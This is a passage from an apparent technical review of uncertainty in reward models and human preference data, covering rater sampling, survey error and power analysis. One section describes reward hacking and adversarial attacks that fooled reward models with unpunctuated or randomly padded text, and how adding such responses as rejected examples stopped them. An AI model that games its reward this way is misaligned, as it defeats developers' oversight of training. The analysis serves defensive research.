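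They then scored the preferred responses in four categories of RewardBench. The variance across the ten heads averaged more than 4 in every category, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. If reward differences varied that much, the error would be very serious, since a difference of 0 implies a win rate of 50% and a difference of 2 implies 88%.

But these are variances of raw rewards, so they include variation in the arbitrary constants. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also plot the variance of the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. This variance is well above zero, so the heads disagree about more than a constant. The paper gives no summary figure for it, and the figure of 4 for raw rewards cannot be used instead.

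The ten reward models all use the same frozen features, although the paper describes them as independently trained. Fitting a linear head to frozen features is a logistic regression, which normally has one best solution, so with enough training all ten heads should converge on the same reward differences. They were trained for only half a pass through the data, so much of their disagreement probably comes from their random starting values. If so, more training would reduce the disagreement without any new evidence about what people prefer.

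Other ensembles preserve this randomness on purpose. *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues use a penalty that can keep each head near its random starting point, so that the heads do not all become the same. How much the heads disagree then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Their disagreement may still identify the pairs where the reward model is least certain, but it is not a standard error.

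### Comparing methods of estimating uncertainty

*RewardUQ* tested four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second trains eight LoRA adapters, which are sets of adjustments that affect the whole model. The third switches off random parts of a DPO-trained model 20 times and compares the results. The fourth applies the linear theory above, training one head on a frozen model and calculating the variance from the information matrix.

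Each method produces an interval around the reward for every response. The paper calls a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. Its main score goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones. The reward models were trained on datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

The linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it on the smallest dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that froze the language model did much better when they started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, than from an ordinary Qwen 3 model. None of the four methods measures the uncertainty left over from that earlier training.

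The intervals, which are not ordinary confidence intervals, extend two standard deviations either side of the reward for the small networks and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the linear head. The linear method also omits the weights p(1 − p) to save computation. These weights never exceed 0.25, so where the data rather than the regularization determine the result, the calculated standard deviation is at most about half the theoretical value.

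The intervals also treat the two responses separately. If an error raises both rewards by the same amount, the difference between them can be certain even though the intervals overlap. If the errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single reward, but the intervals stop overlapping only when the rewards differ by twice the margin of error for a single reward.

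*RewardUQ* reports that the intervals were well calibrated for two representative models, with an error below 0.01. This error increases only when the observed frequency of choices falls outside an interval, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. A low error therefore doesn't show that the intervals are the right width.

### Resampling raters and prompts

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble trained on one dataset does not reveal errors that they all share. If the raters happened to prefer shorter answers than most people do, every member will learn that preference. If the members start from the same pretrained model and it cannot distinguish real citations from invented ones, they may all give both the same reward, and their agreement may make the estimate look certain.

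Differences between raters can add much more uncertainty than chance in their individual choices. Suppose 40 raters supply a million comparisons, and the weight they put on brevity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters. The average weight then has a standard error of 0.5/√40, or about 0.08, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. Chance in the individual choices would add only about 0.002 if the two responses in each comparison differed in brevity by one unit. A developer who resampled single comparisons, or only changed the seed, would miss almost all of the uncertainty.

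A bootstrap that resamples whole raters can estimate how much a reward model's predictions vary. If 40 raters supplied the data, the developer draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of a rater's comparisons each time that rater is drawn. The developer then trains a new reward model on this dataset with a new seed and uses it to predict the differences in reward for a fixed set of test pairs. After about 20 repeats, the standard deviation of each predicted difference estimates the combined variation due to raters, individual choices and the seed. That estimate has a standard error of about 16%.

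Resampling whole prompts instead of raters would measure the variation due to prompts in the same way. The developer can remove the variance due to the random seed by retraining several times on the original data with different seeds and subtracting the variance across those runs. Adding the rater and prompt variances together would count the randomness in individual choices twice. Neither bootstrap measures the variation due to the choice of pretrained model, so the developer would have to repeat the procedure with at least one other pretrained model.

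For a linear head on a frozen model, there is a shortcut that requires no retraining. For each rater r, add up the prediction errors multiplied by the feature differences:

g_r = Σ (choice − p) z

The variance of a predicted difference is then approximately

z₀ᵀ I⁻¹ (Σ g_r g_rᵀ) I⁻¹ z₀

A rater's random errors largely cancel within g_r, but consistent errors, such as those from a rater who prefers shorter answers than the model predicts, add up and increase the variance. This approximation works poorly with only a few raters.

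The most direct way to measure this variation would be to hire a second group of raters, give them new prompts, train a second reward model on their labels and compare it with the first. The experiments above all reuse existing labels, which in the seed study came from an AI judge. Their results therefore exclude the variation from recruiting different people, which could be the largest source.

### Uncertainty about the average and disagreement among people

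Collecting more data makes the estimated average preference more precise, but it does not reduce disagreement between people. With a 75–25 split, the standard error of the log-odds falls from 0.23 after 100 comparisons to 0.023 after 10,000, but a quarter of choices still differ from the majority.

A 75/25 split between A and B can have more than one explanation. Everyone might find the choice difficult and pick A 75% of the time, or three quarters of people might always pick A while the rest always pick B. If each person chooses only once, both explanations predict the same data. Distinguishing between them requires repeated choices by the same people or other information about those people.

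An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model represents disagreement as a smaller difference in reward. Suppose half of all raters prefer A with log-odds of 3 and the other half have log-odds of −1. The average log-odds is 1, but A wins only 61% of the pooled choices, so a reward model trained on them would estimate a difference of 0.45, the same as for two responses that everyone finds similar. Fang and colleagues observed this shrinkage in reward models trained on the share of votes for each response, which gave smaller differences than models trained only on the majority's choice.

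Some reward models try to represent disagreement separately by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the probability that a rater prefers A is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean difference of 0.67 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives 75%. So does a mean difference of 6.7 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine this overall scale, however many of them a developer collects.

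Their solution is to also ask whether each response passes a low quality threshold and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people say that a response passes the low threshold and 50% say that it passes the high one, its mean score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures for another response are 69% and 50%, its mean is still 1, but its standard deviation is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

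In one test, reward models were trained on about 20,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The ordinary model scored 79.4% on RewardBench, and a model that added a standard deviation but not the extra questions scored 78.7%. Three versions with the extra questions scored between 79.9% and 83.8%. AI judges or a Skywork reward model answered those questions, which gave these versions information the other models did not get, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. The answers also came from a single AI score per response, which contains no direct evidence of disagreement among people. Asking several people about each response would provide that evidence.

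### What happens when a chatbot trains against the errors

Choosing the response with the highest reward favours good responses, but also those that the reward model overrates. Suppose that true quality varies among responses with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. The best of 16 responses by reward will have an average reward of 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25. If four times as much data halves the errors, the average quality rises to 1.58, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model.

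Errors of this kind reduce the benefit of search but do not make its results worse than no search. Search can give worse results when the reward model makes large errors on rare, unusual responses. Suppose one response in a thousand is nonsense with a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it higher than any ordinary response. For simplicity, assume the reward model scores all other responses perfectly.

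| Number of responses to choose from | Average quality if none is nonsense | Chance of choosing nonsense | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% | −0.7 |

As the number of candidate responses grows, the reward of the chosen response keeps rising, while its quality rises and then falls. This pattern is called over-optimization, or reward hacking when the chatbot learns to produce responses with high reward but low quality. If better data made these misleading responses ten times rarer, the highest-reward response out of 1,000 would have an average quality of 2.6.

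Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models reveals these errors. They trained two smaller reward models, with different seeds, on labels from a large reward model, which also stood in for true quality. On ordinary chatbot responses, disagreement between the two smaller models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). They then trained another chatbot to write responses that one of the two scored highly and the other scored poorly. On these responses, the correlation was −0.70.

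Disagreement between seeds therefore seems useful for detecting strange responses, but not for choosing among ordinary ones. The second correlation partly reflects how the team found the responses. The first reward model gave them all fairly high rewards, so disagreement mostly measured how low the second model's reward was. The result shows that a different seed is often enough to avoid the error, but the search could not find responses that both models overrated.

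The same method also succeeded in more than 80% of attacks on three leading reward models of the time, with up to 340 billion parameters. The successful responses included text without punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. When Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses per round to the training data as rejected examples, the attack stopped working after two rounds. Chatbots could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

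This suggests that the kind of data matters more for over-optimization than the total number of comparisons. In the length and accuracy example, adding 950 comparisons in which the longer answer is more accurate would leave the standard error for long, inaccurate answers at 0.28, while adding 50 in which the longer answer is less accurate would reduce it to 0.20. More comparisons of ordinary responses can raise held-out accuracy without making the reward model harder to exploit.

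Developers can also use the variance during the chatbot's training. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, against the average reward of their ten heads and judged the results with a larger reward model. With ordinary training, 29% of 80 runs ended with a lower score than the starting model. Penalising changes more heavily where the heads disagreed reduced this to 5%, with about the same average score.

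The comparison is not entirely fair, because the penalty in the second version is proportional to the variance. If the variances were similar to those on RewardBench, this penalty was on average more than four times as strong, and a stronger uniform penalty might also have made the runs more consistent. Arbitrary constants in the rewards would have strengthened the variance-based penalty further. All the runs used the same ten heads, so the 29% reflects chance in the chatbot's training, not the effect of training the reward model on new data.

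Their theory predicts the effect of more data by treating the error in each reward as independent. Four times as much data then halves every standard error, which doubles the distance, in standard errors, between the expected result and the starting point. If the risk of ending below the starting model is 39%, four times as much data lowers it to 29%, and 16 times as much lowers it to 13%. The actual benefit could be smaller, because similar responses share errors and training can move a chatbot towards these errors.

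A best-of-N test, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, can miss a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a version trained on majority votes and the version with an unanchored standard deviation picked responses about equally well. But when a chatbot was trained against them, the majority-vote and unanchored versions quickly deteriorated through reward hacking. Reward models with the two extra quality questions remained stable throughout training. In the best-of-N test, these models chose better responses when the team subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward.

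## Whom the raters represent and which errors more data cannot remove

The calculations so far mostly treat the raters as a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter. If they are not, collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and their methods apply fairly directly to preference data.

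### How survey researchers plan a sample

Survey researchers start by naming the population they want to describe. For a chatbot, this could be its current users, all adults in a country, or doctors if the chatbot answers medical questions. The researchers then sample people from that population, ideally at random, and weight the answers to correct for over- or underrepresented groups. They choose a sample size that gives them the precision they need for the smallest group they want to report on.

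Suppose people over 55 make up 35% of a chatbot's users but only 10% of 1,000 raters, who make one comparison each. Each older rater gets a weight of 0.35/0.10, or 3.5, and everyone else gets 0.65/0.90, or 0.72. If older people prefer model B 40% of the time and others prefer it 60% of the time, model B's win rate is 58% before weighting and 53% after. Unequal weights also increase the variance, so the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 590.

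Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that go into the weights. If the older people who sign up for online rating work are keener on technology than other older people, giving them more weight does not correct for that difference. In the *PluriHarms* benchmark (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 online raters judged how harmful each of 150 prompts was. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variance came from differences between prompts, so traits explain a larger share of the disagreement between people than these figures suggest. Still, weighting by age or education can correct only the disagreement that age or education predicts.

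The margin of error for all 1,000 raters is about 3 percentage points. A group that makes up 5% of the population has about 50 members in the sample, and its margin of error is

1.96 × 0.5/√50 = 14 percentage points

A proportional sample of 1,000 raters includes about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so an observed win rate of 50% in that group is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes 385 members, which means about 7,700 raters if each group is sampled in proportion to its size. Recruiting 385 people from the small group and 615 from the rest achieves the same margin with 1,000 raters. If the small group is then weighted down to its 5% share, the margin of error for the whole population is 3.8 points, compared with 3.1 for a proportional sample of 1,000.

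Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring an overall preference. With n raters split into two equal halves, each half's win rate has a variance of 0.25/(n/2). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, or 1/n, which is four times the variance of the overall win rate. Detecting a difference of a given size between the halves therefore takes four times as many raters as detecting an overall margin of that size:

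| What the study should detect, with 80% power | Raters, one comparison each |
|---|---|
| An overall win rate 5 points from 50% | 785 |
| A 5-point difference between two equal halves | 3,140 |
| A 5-point difference between a 5% group and everyone else | 16,500 |

If the difference between two halves of the rater pool is half as large as the overall margin, detecting it takes 16 times as many raters as detecting the margin itself. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters is a poor substitute for recruiting more people, because one rater's choices tend to be alike.

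### When raters need to be representative

A representative sample is expensive, and some projects do not need one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They can extend the developer's own judgment to cases that the developer has no time to examine. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with it. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of handling disagreement:

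| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People likely to judge as the developer would | Treat it as noise and take the majority |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | The majority is usually defensible |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Record how opinion divides |
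| Hold authority | A random or representative sample | Apply a fair rule, such as majority vote |

The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. If raters are meant to extend a developer's judgment, the developer can compare their labels with its own. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check for that role and for factual questions, but Coyne considers it inappropriate when raters represent a population, because the population itself may be divided.

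These roles require very different sample sizes. The 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT could be enough to apply a company's guidelines. As a sample of the public, 40 people give a margin of error of 15 points on any question where each person has a fixed view, no matter how many comparisons they make.

A developer might avoid recruiting a large sample by asking raters how other people would judge a response. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggest that such answers can show whether one group reliably reflects another group's opinions. If it does, the developer may need fewer raters from the second group. Testing this still takes a reasonable number of people from both groups.

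Coyne argues that raters' authority requires the developer's consent as well as a representative sample. One objection is that raters cannot have authority independent of a developer that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that a developer could grant such independence, as governments do when they create agencies that make decisions at arm's length. But if the developer remains free to ignore the result, a representative panel seems to provide only evidence about public opinion.

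Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate dimensions instead of choosing one role for the whole task. Trained staff could check compliance with the developer's policies, doctors could check medical claims, and a sample of the public could judge what is offensive. Only the judgments of offensiveness need a representative sample, so the developer can spend its recruitment budget on that sample.

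### What datasets built for diversity can say about groups

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each person for six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. For the UK and the US, they recruited samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. They used a lower limit of 300 people, the smallest sample for which representativeness was guaranteed. Elsewhere, they set quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of participants. The recruitment process therefore determined the sample size, rather than a calculation of the differences the dataset should detect.

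*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries.

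The table gives the margin of error for a question that each person answers once:

| Sample | People per country | Margin for the country | Margin for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, UK or US | 300 | 5.7 points | 25 points (15 people) |
| Community Alignment, balanced subset | 443 on average | 4.7 points | 21 points (22 people) |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 3,000 on average | 1.8 points | 8 points (150 people) |

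PRISM and Community Alignment provide a rough description of a country but little information about a small minority within it. Community Alignment has more than eight times as many comparisons as PRISM but only about one and a half times as many people per country, so its margins of error are just slightly smaller.

Kirk and colleagues found large shifts in model rankings between groups. For example, Mistral-7B gained seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B lost seven in Asia. But they found that random samples of 100 participants are so noisy that the top ten models are roughly tied. A regional shift is good evidence of different preferences only if it is larger than the shifts in random samples of the same size. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that letting people choose their topics and using so many models limit the dataset's statistical power.

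They also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population rated lower. Panels drawn from only one group, such as men, tended to choose models that suited other people less well. No model in the US sample had more than a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four on offer, and that disagreement would remain even if the developer asked the entire population.

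HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the recruitment company Prolific, is the largest of these projects by number of people. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 participants in the UK and the US compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. They recruited from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the results to census data. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

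Even this is a small sample for ranking 28 models, which form 378 pairs. Each group made only five to seven comparisons per pair, and each model appeared in about 130 to 190 of a group's comparisons. If a group's data were analysed alone, each model's score would have a 95% interval of plus or minus 50 to 60 points on Arena's scale. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all the data. It gives each language model an overall score, adds an adjustment for each group, and pulls the adjustments towards zero when the evidence for them is weak.

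A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people over 55. Some of these differences are due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models scored too close together to rank reliably. However, the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected all three types of group roughly equally. The larger differences for age are therefore probably at least partly real.

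Even a large leaderboard can have few votes from some subgroups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later version of HUMAINE with 174,000 votes. After restricting the data to 15 models, it had 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. The smallest group therefore had about 13 votes per pair of models, which gives a standard error of 14 percentage points.

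Developers can also generate preference data from existing surveys. *PLURAL* (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which is nationally representative in 92 countries, to create about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 of those countries. Training on these examples reduced the distance between a model's answers and a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong baselines. The precision of such data still depends on how many people answered the original survey. The model that converts general values into preferences between responses can also introduce errors.

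### Total survey error

Survey researchers use the term total survey error for the combined effect of everything that makes an estimate differ from the truth. Besides sampling error, it includes errors from leaving people out of the pool, from differences between those who agree to take part and those who refuse, from the wording of questions, and from processing the answers. A larger sample reduces the errors that vary at random, but it does not reduce bias, which pushes every answer or the whole sample in one direction.

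The typical size of the total error is

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose the raters favour long answers more than the chatbot's users do, which raises model B's win rate by 3 points.

| Comparisons | Standard error | Total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 53% |
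| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.04 points | almost none |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 3.00 points | almost none |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons costs a hundred times as much and reduces the total error by only 0.4 points. Halving the bias with the original 1,000 comparisons reduces the total error to 2.2 points. The last column is perhaps more worrying, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

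The evaluator does not know the bias, but can estimate it by running a smaller study with carefully recruited raters and comparing the results. Detecting a 3-point bias with 80% power takes about 2,180 independent comparisons in the smaller study, even if the large dataset has no sampling error. An evaluator who has collected that many might prefer to use the smaller study on its own.

In a 2024 position paper, Stephanie Eckman, Barbara Plank and Frauke Kreuter argue that AI developers should learn from survey research when they collect labels. For evaluation, the case seems strong to both methodologists and developers, because a win rate is much like a poll result. For training, the strength of the case depends on how much a bias in the labels affects the finished chatbot, which is harder to measure.

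### Preferences that the responses cannot reveal

Raters can only choose between the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only ever writes secular answers, no number of comparisons will reveal that some people prefer the religious one.

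To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues had the 15,000 people in their survey choose between responses written to express different values, and compared their choices with 21 language models' responses to the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all of the models' English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary responses from one model included a response with traditional values.

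Zhang and colleagues raised the figure from 15% to 60% by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. They then had an AI judge label PRISM's prompts according to a particular value and trained models on the result. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more often than before. With the deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge provided the labels in both cases, so the difference was due to the responses.

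A question can also fail when the conversation gives raters nothing to judge. In HUMAINE, participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. If the second explanation is right, a few hundred conversations about risky situations would help more than thousands of extra ones about cooking and sport.

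### Order and wording

Suppose that in 6% of comparisons, raters pick the left-hand response without reading either one. If model B always appears on the left, two equally good models will produce a win rate of 53% for B, a 3-point bias that no amount of data removes. The evaluator can easily remove it by randomising the order. The same habit then adds random noise and shrinks the true margin by 6%, which 13% more comparisons can make up for.

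The effect of wording is harder to remove by randomising, because no question has a neutral version to average towards. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the way researchers collect labels affects the performance of models trained on those labels. Coyne points out that raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are being told to apply someone else's standard, while raters asked whether the system should be able to produce an output are invited to decide for themselves. A developer who changes the wording between batches may therefore mistake the effect of the new question for a change in preferences.

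Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. This does not show that their original choices were arbitrary, since they might well choose the same face again. The paper adapts the method to raters of AI responses.

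### Whether recorded choices are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that before deciding how to combine raters' answers, developers should check whether the answers express preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses reward models.) They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to answer despite having no opinion.

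Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, which depend on what they happen to notice. A third problem is that raters may understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree even though each is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons do reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse response.

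When raters with no opinion pick at random, they add only noise, which a larger sample can average out. But if they fall back on a cue that favours one model, such as length, they add bias that more data cannot remove. When raters interpret the question differently, more data gives a precise average of answers to several questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues' direct evidence comes partly from PRISM, where some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected cases for being inconsistent, these proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

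Some of these cases could also be explained by the other responses shown at the same time. PRISM participants rated up to four responses side by side, so a person could rate the same greeting higher next to three poor replies than next to three lively ones, even if their order of preference had not changed. Comparisons avoid this problem, so inconsistent ratings may overstate how inconsistent choices are.

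The researchers tested for wording effects with three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's harm scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. PluriHarms never repeats a prompt exactly, so it is unclear how much ratings would have varied with identical wording. The best evidence of a wording effect is a pair of requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor, which averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Random inconsistency would mostly cancel out across 91 raters, so a gap of 15 points must reflect the wording or a difference in meaning that the researchers missed.

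### The filtering experiment

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation within random groups of the same rater's scores, then split the raters at the median ratio. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful.

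The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when ratings were drawn only from the more consistent half of the raters instead of from all of them, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper's headline figure is close to the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so it appears to include changes from removing the consistent raters as well. The 13.2-point shift in average rating that the paper attributes to filtering is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

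Some verdicts would change even if the raters were split at random. Each simulated vote has five raters, but the filtered votes draw them from a pool of about 50 people instead of 100. If 53 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have the opposite majority about a quarter of the time. PluriHarms deliberately includes many such borderline prompts. If the share of raters who consider a prompt harmful is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, a random half would change about 12 of the 150 verdicts. If it is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 6 would change. Chance could therefore explain all 11 changes in one half and a good part of the 17 in the other. Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how many changes chance doesn't explain, but the experiment didn't include this control.

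The measure of inconsistency is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. If one rater scores five increasingly dangerous prompts about weapons at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores all five above 90, the first counts as less consistent under this measure but may be more attentive.

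This could also explain why more inconsistent raters gave lower harm scores on average (a correlation of −0.65). People who give similar scores to everything in a harmful theme are probably those who find all of it harmful. Removing the other raters would then make the panel stricter without making it more reliable. It would also change whom the panel represents, which matters if the raters are supposed to speak for the public.

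Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this filtering improves reward models. Their practical proposal, which does not depend on the experiment, is to show each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Twenty repeats are too few to measure one rater's consistency precisely. If a rater makes the same choice 80% of the time, the standard error is 9 points, so a developer who excludes everyone below 75% will lose many reliable raters. But across 40 raters, 800 repeats are enough to measure the average consistency to within about 3 points. Developers can use that average to compare two versions of a question and keep the one people answer more consistently.

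## Whether power analysis is used and whether it should be required

Researchers who ask people to judge language models almost never calculate in advance how many judgments they need. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used human judges to evaluate longer generated texts. None of the papers used a power analysis to set the sample size. If they were a random sample, the true share of such papers that use one could still be as high as about 1%.

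### What surveys of papers have found

Earlier counts look similar. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. The median human evaluation covered 100 items, ranging from 2 to 5,400. Only 55% of papers specified the number of participants, and a third tested whether their human evaluation results were statistically significant. The team's follow-up, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), found significance testing in 23% of papers, a figure cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022).

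Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons between a new model and the best existing one, from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference. All the comparisons used rating scales. Researchers tested 100 items or fewer in 69% of cases and more than 200 in only 18%. The papers omitted the number of ratings per item in 34% of cases, the number of workers in 28% and the number of items in 7%. Gehrmann and colleagues looked at 48 human evaluations published in 2021 and found that 12 included a significance test and none included a power analysis.

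Practice varies by subfield. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found significance tests in 27 of 39 human evaluations of text summaries. Mei and colleagues found that only 9% of the papers they read reported statistical metrics for their human evaluation, even though they gave credit for any information at all. The surveys cover different tasks and define their categories differently, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that standards have fallen.

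The median sample in the 2024–25 papers was 170 items, and the most common number of raters was three. For independent comparisons, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is

1.4 / √n

which gives 10.7 points for 170 comparisons. A study of that size can therefore reliably detect a win rate of about 61%, but not one of 55%. With only three raters, differences between them would make it less sensitive still.

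Researchers who want to plan their sample sizes also have little data on how much raters differ, since only one of the 48 evaluations from 2021 was published with its human ratings.

### What checklists and templates require

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of human annotation from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over this period but remained uneven, with the largest gaps in studies that evaluate models. Halfway through the period, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which authors complete when they submit a paper. In the version conferences used in 2025, the questions about annotators cover instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review and demographics, but not the reason for the sample size.

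Some voluntary templates go further. One datasheet for human evaluations includes the question "What is the statistical power of the sample size?" The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a power analysis "or other sample size justification", along with the smallest effects the study could detect. The template also covers clustering, multiple comparisons and stopping early when results look good.

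### Two studies that planned their size

*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* compares 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Participants listened to an original recording and to computer performances of two of the resulting scores, then chose the performance closer to the original. The researchers wanted to rank all 24 systems, mainly to find out which automatic measures agree with listeners. They therefore simulated whole studies instead of calculating the power to detect a difference within one pair, which was of little use for this purpose. A simulated study succeeded if its ranking and top five were stable and different ways of combining the votes agreed.

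| Participants, 30 comparisons each | Total comparisons | Simulated studies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 87% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

The team targeted 90% power, which required at least 80 participants. They aimed for about 100 in case some dropped out, and ended up with 106 participants and 3,180 comparisons.

The study chose a definition of power that fits its purpose, but a high probability of "recovering the ranking" is easy to misread. The 3,180 comparisons cover 276 pairs, or fewer than 12 per pair on average. In the final Bradley–Terry scores, 16 of the 23 gaps between neighbouring systems are smaller than 0.12, a win rate below 53%, and the standard error of such a gap is at least 0.17. So the study separates good systems from bad ones, which is enough for checking automatic measures, but leaves the order of most neighbours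 undecided. The success rates also depend on how far apart the simulated systems were, which the appendix doesn't list.

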